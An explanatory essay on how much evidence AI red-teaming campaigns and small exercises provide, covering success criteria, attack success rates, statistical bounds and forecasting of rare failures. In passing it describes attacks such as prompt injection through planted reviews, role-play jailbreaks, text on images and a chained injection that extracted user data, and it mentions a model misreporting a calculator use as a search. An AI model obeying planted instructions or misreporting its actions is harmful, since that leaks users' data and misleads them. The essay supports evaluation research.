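# Large red-teaming campaigns and small red-team exercises: what each can show about an AI system

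## Red-team exercises, campaigns and the claims made from them

Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find out how it fails. Attackers of an AI system mostly use the channels open to any user: they write messages, upload documents or plant text where the system will read it, and try to draw out behaviour that the developer has forbidden. Developers cite the results in safety reports as evidence that a system is fit for release. The effort behind those results can range from a few colleagues spending an afternoon typing in several dozen probes to a company collecting hundreds of thousands of attacks from paid crowds, competition entrants or attack programs.

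For example, an online shop might use a language model with access to its order database as a customer-service assistant. The assistant may tell customers about their own orders but must not disclose anyone else's account data. The target system is the assistant together with its instructions, its database access and any filters around it. A goal is the specific bad behaviour an attacker tries to obtain, such as disclosing another customer's home address. An attempt is one attack against one system, whether a single message or a whole conversation, and an attacker may make many attempts at one goal. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the system's defences and replies.

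A reviewer (a person) or an automated judge (a program) then decides whether the attempt succeeded. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual kinds of automated judge: a keyword search, a trained text classifier, or a second language model that grades the reply. A finding is a recorded success that other people can check. On the platform described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), each finding includes a severity rating, a score for how fully the target complied, the attacker's prompt, the target's reply, and a link to the full conversation.

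Deciding whether an attack succeeded is harder than it sounds. An assistant might reply that it has just emailed another customer's address to the attacker when no email ever left the server. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around ten open-source applications in which AI agents act through software tools, includes a similar scenario. A third-party seller posts a product review, hoping that a buyer's shopping agent will read it and email the buyer's account and order details to the seller. The program that checks for success searches the outgoing email for real customer data, because an agent may say it disclosed something when it didn't. An attempt can also end without testing the agent, since a timeout doesn't show that the agent resisted the attack.

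Reviewers disagree, and judges can reject real successes or accept real failures. A judge's true positive rate is the share of real successes it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of real failures it accepts. Calibration means getting reviewers or judges to apply the same written standard and measuring their errors against reference labels. Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what would be expected by chance.

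### Where the practice came from

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems. The term has a fairly settled meaning in that field. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a red team in its computer-security glossary as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attacks on an organisation, to show what successful attacks would do and which defences work.

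*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested extending red teaming to AI. But according to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) observes that AI red teaming includes break-ins but increasingly also means provoking a model into undesired or incorrect replies. Whether a reply is undesirable is often a matter of judgement. A US executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this definition doesn't specify which flaws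 to look for, who should look for them, or how to record what they find. They compared six exercises on well-known models and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria of assessment, so a reader learns very little from being told only that a system was red-teamed.

### What a campaign has besides volume

In a small red-team exercise, a few people write probes by hand, usually without a sampling plan or a count of all attempts. A campaign is a planned effort with set goals, thousands of logged attempts or more, and a fixed procedure for judging them. Most of its value as evidence comes from the planning, though press releases tend to lead with the number of attempts.

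The plan starts with a threat model, which defines who attacks, with what access and effort, for which goals, and what counts as success. For the shop, the attacker might be a person with an ordinary customer account and an hour to spend, who can't see the assistant's instructions and wants another customer's data. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which treats AI red teaming as a branch of the older security practice, criticizes AI red teams for often skipping this step, or for attacking the model while ignoring easier routes to the same goal. The team should write the threat model before the first attempt, because a team that writes it afterwards can, even without being dishonest, fit the definition of success to whatever it found.

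The exercise should also have a rule for choosing goals, because attackers who choose their own tend to return to what works. Feffer and colleagues report that some evaluators with limited time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. In the shop, attackers might keep asking for order histories and never try the account-recovery procedure.

Results also depend on who attacks which system. The team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome significantly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If one team attacks the old version of an assistant and another attacks the new one, the difference in results reflects both the change in the assistant and the difference between the teams. The standard solution is to assign attackers to versions at random.

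A campaign also needs a record of failed attempts, which people working by hand rarely keep. They save the screenshot of the leak and close the forty windows in which nothing happened. Nobody can reconstruct those attempts later, and any rate has to count them in its denominator. Finally, a campaign needs one judging procedure for all attempts, so that a partial address counts the same every time.

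A campaign can send many prompts without trying many kinds of attack. A script that rewrites one request for a stranger's address 5,000 times, with different names and degrees of politeness, has one goal, one technique and no threat model. Human crowds can produce similar repetition. Purpura and colleagues cite evidence that crowdsourced attacks tend to follow templates without greatly widening the range of attacks. Replies to near-copies of a prompt resemble one another, so each copy adds less information than a fresh attempt would. The effective sample size is the number of independent attempts that would give as much information as the correlated ones collected. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between replies within a template. On those assumptions, 1,000 prompts are worth about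 290 independent ones. The number of distinct failures that survive validation and recur on a second try is a better measure of what an automated attacker has achieved. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes these among its measures.

A small exercise can have most of what the script lacks. GreyZone contains only 46 scenarios, but each specifies the starting state, the policy to protect, the attacker's objective and limits, and the check for success. If two people worked through five such scenarios and logged everything, they would have a threat model, set goals and a judging procedure, and would lack only a large number of attempts.

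Attackers in a red-team exercise can adapt to the system in front of them, which is the advantage of red teaming over a fixed test set, and so much planning could destroy it. GreyZone suggests preserving it partly by fixing the goal and the success check but letting the attacker choose the attack. A list of goals still can't include a failure that nobody has imagined. Majumdar and colleagues go further and argue that the hunt for clever breaks misses the original purpose of red teaming, which was to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, preferably before anything is built. For that purpose, a loose conversation among a few well-chosen people may work better than any campaign, though it won't produce a rate.

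### Existence, rate and absence

Three different claims about the shop assistant can come out of a red-team effort, and they need different support.

The claim that a particular failure can happen is a claim of existence, so one example is enough, such as an attempt in which the assistant gives one customer another customer's address. The claim depends on the success criterion, on that attempt being judged correctly, and on a record complete enough (system version, settings, the whole conversation) for someone else to try it again. The number of failed attempts and the way the team picked its goals don't affect it. The threat model still matters for relevance, since a leak that requires an administrator's password is little evidence that an ordinary customer could cause one. A small exercise can establish existence as firmly as a campaign can, but a campaign has more chances to find the failure.

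Claiming that a failure happens at a given rate takes far more evidence. An attack success rate (ASR) is the number of successes divided by a stated denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. Suppose a team sets 50 goals, makes 20 attempts at each, and records 30 leaks. That is 3% of attempts. If all 30 leaks concern two of the goals, the team reached 4% of its goals; if each leak concerns a different goal, it reached 60%. Kaur found a similar problem in the model card, the developer's published description, of Anthropic's Claude 2. The card reported harmful responses for four of 328 test prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses per prompt. Users receive individual responses, and readers can't work out from the published figures what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful.

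A rate therefore depends on the log of failures, the rule for choosing goals, the judge's false positives and false negatives, and the independence of the attempts. Independence is easy to get wrong with skilled people. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial would require a different operator to start afresh, with no shared notes.

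The claim that the shop's owner most wants to make, "We looked and it does not happen", is also the hardest to support. It needs everything that a claim about a rate needs, and it also depends on whether the attackers would have found the leak if there had been one. To check this, Kaur proposes a positive control, in which the team runs the same procedure against a reference system known to have the flaw, such as a copy of the assistant with its access check removed. If the team misses the leak there too, its failure to find one in the real assistant is weak evidence that none exists. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them.

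A claim that a failure is absent also depends on coverage, the share of a stated space of goals, attack types, users or conditions that the exercise tested. An assistant might refuse every request typed into the chat window and still obey an instruction hidden in an uploaded invoice. If nobody uploaded an invoice, ten thousand refusals are no evidence that the assistant would resist such an instruction. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result puts an upper limit on the failure rate for the kind of input the testers used, but not for deployment unless something links the two.

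A clean run of a few hundred independent attempts is still substantial evidence that a failure is absent, if that failure would be common when present. The result supports only the claim that attackers of a particular kind made a certain number of attempts under particular conditions and saw no leak. Anyone can use that number to calculate an upper bound on the leak rate under those conditions.

### The number obtained and the quantity wanted

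The trouble with rates and absences stems from a statistical distinction between the estimand, which is the quantity one wants to know, and the estimate, which is the number the exercise produced. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain it with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the people in the trial. Calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, for which the figures are evidence. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other would be invalid, however large the trial, because the estimands differ. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-team studies quite often make equivalent comparisons.

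They propose writing down the estimand as a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts. The success criterion defines exactly which responses count as bad. The goal distribution gives the goals of interest and the weight of each kind. The conditions are the attacker's constraints, resources and information. For the shop, success could mean that any other customer's data reaches the attacker by chat or email. The goals could be 50% addresses, 30% order histories and 20% payment details. The conditions could be an ordinary account, twenty messages, and the same assistant that customers use, including its filters. The estimand is then the probability that an attacker achieves a goal drawn from that distribution under those conditions.

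The overall rate depends on the weight given to each kind of goal. If the assistant gives way on 10% of address goals and never on the others, its rate is 5% with the mixture above. If address goals made up one tenth of the mixture, the same assistant's rate would be 1%.

An exercise can only approximate these parts, using a judge for the success criterion and a finite list of prompts for the goal distribution. Either approximation can be poor. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test for forbidden political activity, and found only one that would clearly break the policy if the model fulfilled it. Several of the others asked whether the model *could* do something. In the shop example, the equivalent mistake would be to ask the assistant whether it can look up other customers' orders and score "yes" as a leak.

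The definition should also include the aggregation rule, which turns results on single attempts into a result for each goal. In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the new method got 392 responses to each harmful request and scored a success if the response that a scoring model picked as most promising was harmful. The established method got one response. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries. For a fairer comparison, they suggest giving the established method 392 tries as well, drawn from the 500 attack variants it had already generated for each request.

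## What a success, a success rate and a run of failures allow one to infer

One verified leak refutes the claim that the shop assistant never discloses another customer's data, but no number of failed attempts can prove the claim, because the next attempt might succeed. Failed attempts can still support an upper limit on how often leaks happen, which a short calculation gives.

### The bound after a clean run

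Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run takes a great deal of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would give a clean run less than 5% of the time. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

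p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is approximately 3/n when n is more than about 30. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

After 20 clean probes, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is 13.9%. An assistant that leaked on one probe in eight would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 20, so the tester can't exclude that rate. After 3,000 clean probes the bound falls to 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 leaks per million similar uses. Lowering the bound to one leak per million takes about three million clean probes.

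The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound. Someone who computes such a bound for every system tested will be wrong about no more than one in 20 on average. The 95% isn't the probability that this particular assistant leaks less than 0.1% of the time, which would also depend on what one believed about the assistant before the test.

A best guess at the rate is lower than the upper bound. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used best guesses in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. They added half a success to each count and one attempt to each total, so that a category with no observed cases wouldn't get a forecast of exactly zero. With that formula, 3,000 clean attempts give an estimate of 167 leaks per million attempts, a sixth of the upper bound.

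A single leak in 3,000 attempts shows that the assistant can leak, but it raises the upper bound on the leak rate only from 0.10% to 0.16%.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every success. Williams and colleagues relaxed this assumption when they searched about 700,000 sampled ChatGPT conversations for new types of misbehaviour. The plain bound for a type that never appears in a sample of that size is about 0.0004%. But they assumed their audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types, any of which the audit might miss. This raised the smallest rate they could claim to detect to 0.00286%, which is nearly seven times the plain bound and corresponds to an average of about 20 appearances in the sample.

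### What the attempts are a sample of

The bound holds for inputs drawn at random from a stated distribution, and "similar uses" means further draws from that distribution. If the shop tests the new assistant on 3,000 messages chosen at random from last month's conversations, the bound applies to next month's messages to the extent that they resemble last month's.

Hand-picked probes are not a random sample from any distribution. If the replies are independent, 20 failures do limit the average success probability of those 20 probes, if sent again, to 13.9%. But the tester doesn't know how those probes compare with what other people will send. Skilled testers choose probes they expect to work, so the success rate among ordinary customers may be far below that bound. It may also be above it, if all the testers overlooked the account-recovery procedure. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026)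 point out a similar problem with attack programs in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. These programs find extreme failures by moving towards prompts that elicit them, so they cannot measure how probable those failures are under a distribution fixed in advance.

OpenAI's data show how far failure rates on test prompts can diverge from those in ordinary use. Its safety reports give failure rates on "Challenging Prompts", which are real user prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these with the rates in ordinary ChatGPT use. For extremist content, neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1 failed on any challenging prompt, yet the rate in ordinary use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.4 also had no failures on the challenging prompts, but its rate in ordinary use was 4.6 per 100,000. Ruling out a rate that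 high would take about 65,000 randomly drawn replies with no failures. For violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the challenging prompts more than doubled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in ordinary use nearly halved.

Across three model releases, the rate in use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven of them. Three of the six misses were the extremism results, where the prompts showed no change. Challenging prompts are therefore poor evidence about rates in ordinary traffic, though they are still useful for their purpose of stressing a model in situations that such traffic rarely contains.

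Adaptive attackers violate the assumption in another way. They base each attempt on the replies so far, and their chance of success changes as they learn, so the 200th attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Kaur recommends counting the whole session as one trial. If ten experts each send 300 probes without success, the 3,000 failures then count as only ten trials, and the upper bound on the chance that another such expert would succeed in a session is 26%. Even that figure holds only if the ten are a random sample of the attackers one worries about, and companies usually recruit whoever is available and good.

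After release, attackers also copy one another. If someone posts a method that works, a larger share of attempts will use it, and a success rate measured on earlier traffic will no longer apply.

### Many attempts at one goal

An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each try works with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of K tries works with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

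If the chance of success per try, p, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten tries, about 50% in 69 and 98% in 392. The threat model should therefore include the number of tries an attacker is allowed. An attacker limited to 20 messages would succeed about 18% of the time at the same p.

Generation Exploitation, the new attack in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized, leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It takes eight replies at each of 49 settings, which gives 392 tries per request. The established attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appends a computed string of characters to the request. Testing more requests would make the 89% and the 31% more precise but not comparable, because the first counts the best of 392 replies and the second counts a single reply.

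Chouldechova and colleagues reran the attack on two Llama 2 chat models to find out how much the settings contributed. They used the same 100 requests and took 49 replies to each request at each of the 49 settings. The average success rate per reply stayed near 20% at almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is.

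This can happen because p differs from request to request. Suppose 100 goals have an average success probability of 1% per try. If every goal has a 1% chance, 392 tries at each will reach about 98 of them. If one goal always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but 392 tries at each will reach only one. Raising the temperature moved the models towards the more even case. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically zero to slightly above it, and even a small chance per try can add up to a large one over hundreds of tries. Readers therefore need results for each goal to work out a many-try rate from a published one-try rate.

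Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repeating a request, without any attack, could produce harmful replies. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods, sent them unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat, and collected 50 replies to each at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The earlier comparison had reported 31% for the same requests with one reply each, and 88% for its best attack, which had about 50 tries. Most of the other attacks scored below 60% on that model.

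The 83% and the 88% come from similar but not identical judges, so the five-point gap means little. Many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, like the political ones described earlier, so 83% overstates how often resampling obtains something harmful. However, the 17 attacks benefited from the same innocent requests. Any new attack that gets many tries should at least have to beat plain resampling with the same number of tries.

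Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took repetition much further. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any attack technique, to five fairly small open-weight models. When each model gave only its most likely reply, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Olmo 3 7B went from 0.3% to 18%. A one-reply test would have shown no difference between Llama and Qwen, and would not have revealed how large the gap between them and Olmo becomes with repetition.

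With 10,000 replies per request, an automated judge has 10,000 chances to err on each request. If it wrongly accepts one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, it will record a success on 63% of the requests that the model never fulfils. The 10,000-reply figures are therefore much more sensitive to judging errors than the one-reply figures.

When the expected number of harmful replies is one, the probability of at least one is about 63%. For example, a model that gives one harmful reply per million queries and receives a million queries a day produces one harmful reply a day on average, but produces none on about 37% of days. Angell and colleagues conflate the average with the probability in a footnote, which is an easy mistake.

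### Attempts that resemble one another

So far we have assumed that attempts are independent. But in a campaign, each tester has favourite tricks and a certain level of skill, so one tester's results resemble each other more than they resemble other testers' results. The intra-tester correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if knowing who made an attempt doesn't help to predict the result, and 1 if all of a tester's attempts have the same result.

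When each tester makes m attempts, every attempt shares some of its luck with m − 1 others. The variance of the overall success rate is then larger than it would be with independent attempts, by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose 100 testers make 100 attempts each, with a correlation of 0.05 between attempts by the same tester. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 10,000 attempts have an effective sample size of 10,000 / 5.95, or about 1,680. Even this small correlation reduces the effective sample size by about five sixths.

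If 300 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, the naive 95% interval around the 3% success rate runs from 2.7% to 3.3%, and the design effect widens it to 2.2% to 3.8%. If none succeed, the design effect raises the upper bound from 0.03% to roughly 0.18%. The second figure is approximate because the design effect corrects variances, and a run with no successes has no variance to correct. Such a run also provides no information about ρ, since every tester got the same result, so the organisers have to take a value from another campaign in which attacks did succeed.

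Asking the same testers for more attempts soon stops helping. With 100 testers and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100 / 0.05 = 2,000, however many attempts each tester makes. Spreading the original 10,000 attempts over 1,000 testers, ten each, would raise the effective sample size to about 6,900. Real campaigns tend to have a smaller effective sample size than the equal-shares formula gives, because a few enthusiasts usually make a large share of the attempts.

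The same formula applies to attempts that share a template or a goal, but different wordings of one request are not interchangeable. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without any attempt at trickery, and the chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would reply harmfully about once in eight million tries, compared with 28% of the time for the worst of the 25 rewordings. Thousands of replies to the original wording would have given a precise estimate for that wording but almost no information about other ways of asking for the same thing.

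### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A chance of one in eight million is too small to measure by counting, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, an old method for estimating rare events. They altered each model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected replies from the altered version, and gave each harmful reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a certain harmful reply one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 100,000, that reply counts as a ten-thousandth of a success. The average weight across all replies, with harmless ones counted as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate.

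The estimates largely agreed with direct counts from 10,000 replies and needed between a tenth and a twentieth as many samples. But this comparison left out requests that produced no harmful reply in 10,000, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems don't have.

A developer may want to go from a small test to a deployment with far more queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to do this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It works as follows:

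1. Draw a few hundred test queries from the distribution expected in deployment.
2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which puts very small probabilities on a more manageable scale.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the fraction of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction against the score.
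5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The result is a forecast of p for the worst of n queries. Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have a p of at least 10^−6 and the top 0.1% have a p of at least 10^−4. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it shrinks by a third each time, from 6 to 4, then to 2.7 and 1.8. The worst of 10,000 queries would produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

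The straight line is an assumption with some theoretical support. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, and the straight line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the way language models improve with training, and partly because it fitted their data.

They tested the method mainly on Claude models from 2024, using generated queries that sought information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the extreme-value method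 produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The paper also reports that 72% of the forecasts came within one order of magnitude of the true value. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given p were more accurate, missing by a factor of six or seven.

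In most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with sampled replies, counting a reply as a success if it contained a telltale keyword. The average error was a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. This was an easier problem, with at most 10,000 deployment queries and larger probabilities.

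The method fails if the test queries don't come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. The attackers in the experiments didn't adapt, but Jones and colleagues say that real attackers may. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, it can vary considerably with the random choice of test queries, and a small test set may not reach the part of the distribution where the points fall on a straight line. The researchers never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, while a popular system handles billions of queries a day. The method also needs about ten queries with a measurable p, so a small exercise that saved only one refusal per probe can use only the zero-success bound.

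Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates and found that 30% of their reworded requests could predict the worst cases among the other 70%. However, they describe the split as random. Unless they kept all the rewordings of a request on the same side, most requests in the 70% had close variants in the 30%, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new goals.

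Eshra and colleagues developed a method that requires only sending prompts and reading replies. It generates prompts at random, keeps those with the worst replies, produces variations whose replies are at least as bad, and repeats. If a tenth of the prompts survive each of four rounds, and a fifth of the final set exceeds the danger threshold, the probability of exceeding it is 0.1^4 × 0.2, or two in 100,000. In their tests, 200 evaluations could be enough to estimate the probability of extremely long replies. However, the prompts are strings of word fragments derived from random numbers, and the probabilities changed considerably with the model used to generate the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

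The most direct way to forecast misbehaviour in ordinary use is to sample the traffic. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. This method got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

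The forecasts did less well on the main test. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The worst error was for cases in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which better engineering might reduce.

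Better engineering won't help detect events that are too rare for the sample. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for it, but they concede that this wouldn't catch a failure that depends on something the new model can do but users never asked for in the old conversations.

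## Reports from small exercises

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks that paid crowdworkers had made on Anthropic's language models. Anthropic staff, testing informally, had also found successful kinds of attack that the released set doesn't contain. One was the role-play attack, in which a tester asks the model to play a malevolent character. When a tester asked for "4chan mode", named after a web forum notorious for abusive posts, the model produced text like the posts on that forum.

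The researchers also saw no attack in the set that asked for a malicious program, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that more domain experts might have thought of it. The researchers could also have mentioned code in the instructions, but they kept those open-ended to encourage creativity. Either way, the gap came from the choice of attackers and their instructions, so another 38,961 attempts from the same crowd could easily have included no such attack.

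The finding is much weaker evidence that small groups search better than crowds. Ganguli and colleagues don't report how many employees took part, how long they spent or how often they failed. The role-play attack exploited the helpfulness of a model trained on human feedback. The staff presumably knew which model they were attacking, but the crowdworkers did not, and only 7,871 of the crowd's attempts were on models of that type. No one listed the attacks that the crowd found and the staff missed. There probably were some, since the researchers describe some of the crowd's attacks as surprising, including clever attempts to obtain misinformation.

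### What a few people with good access can do

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the more than 80 operations the team carried out on over 100 products from 2021 to October 2024. In one operation, the testers used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to find out which internal Python functions a system had. They then planted instructions in material the system would read, which made it write a script calling those functions. They ran the script and extracted private user data. The testers wrote all the malicious prompts by hand.

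The second step depended on what the testers learned in the first, and the whole sequence depended on their seeing the product as a set of connected parts. A crowdworker with a chat window and half an hour would have had little chance of completing it. The best argument for small exercises is that a few people who share what they know can follow one lead through a whole system, while a crowd mostly produces separate attempts.

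Knowing the system also saves effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm a product could do and work backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Testers don't need to try instructions written in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, on a small model that can't read it. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model used for creative writing.

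Experts are also needed to judge the replies. Microsoft's team found that language models can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content fairly well but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, or chemical and biological weapons, so it brought in specialists. Anthropic's crowd study had no specialists to judge replies. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and the researchers weren't sure that those workers could tell a working recipe from a useless one. Microsoft has since sought wider expertise through an alliance with universities, researchers and regional experts, presented in July 2026 in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026).

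OpenAI has recruited outside experts to test its models since 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of access, from an early model with no safeguards to the product as customers use it. Testers of an early model can find abilities that later refusals would hide, and a developer is unlikely to give thousands of strangers access to such a model. But the results don't describe the released product, and later changes may make them obsolete, so a report on such an exercise has to name the version tested.

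Open-ended testing by people with relevant knowledge can find failures that nobody had planned to look for. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that talks with users aloud, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice in its replies without being tricked into it. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in base64 and similar formats, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could hide a message for another to read.

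Small exercises can require few resources because simple attacks often work. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often worked as well as attacks that compute an optimised input, which need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. One model that accepted images and text usually refused illegal requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the same kind of request on top of a picture.

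Expert time is expensive. Ahmad and colleagues call their form of red teaming resource-intensive and doubt that poorer organisations could do it at scale. Of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, two used experts over six to seven months, while crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Full costs had not been published for any of the six, so outsiders can't work out whether experts or crowds find more problems per dollar.

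The last advantage is quick repair. Microsoft's testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file to make the server request internal resources. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. DALL-E testers got around the ban on sexual images by using visual synonyms, which are words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release.

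The first of these repairs is much easier to confirm than the second. An engineer can check which version of FFmpeg is running and whether it can reach the network. A model that has learned to refuse a request may still comply on a later try, and a few refusals can't rule that out. Turning findings into larger tests helps. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many prompts similar to the testers' and used a classifier to check that the system either refused each one or rewrote it acceptably. The larger test can measure a repair much more precisely, but only for the kinds of attack that the original testers thought of.

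### What the reports leave out

Bullwinkel and 25 colleagues present five case studies from more than 80 operations, but none from an operation that found nothing. They don't report how many people worked on an operation, how many hours it took or how many attempts failed. One case study is about how a chatbot responds to users in distress, such as someone who has lost a loved one, but it describes only the scenarios and not the responses.

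In another case study, the testers asked an image generator for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. This procedure could produce a rate, but the paper shows four representative images and gives no counts.

The researchers acknowledge that a team that has found a prompt that produces a harmful reply may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again. Part of their solution is PyRIT, the team's open-source attack software, which can repeat and vary prompts automatically. PyRIT has caused a major shift away from fully manual work, so the account isn't only about small exercises. Readers often can't tell whether a finding came from a few people typing prompts or from a large number of generated ones.

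Ahmad and colleagues explain how OpenAI chooses and instructs its testers, but they too give no team sizes, hours or counts of failed attempts. (They call their exercises "campaigns", meaning any effort with a specific scope.) OpenAI usually asks testers to record each finding in a set format, with the prompt and reply, the category, a risk rating and the reasons for that rating. Because this format covers only findings, a tester could submit the same 30 entries after 40 attempts or 4,000.

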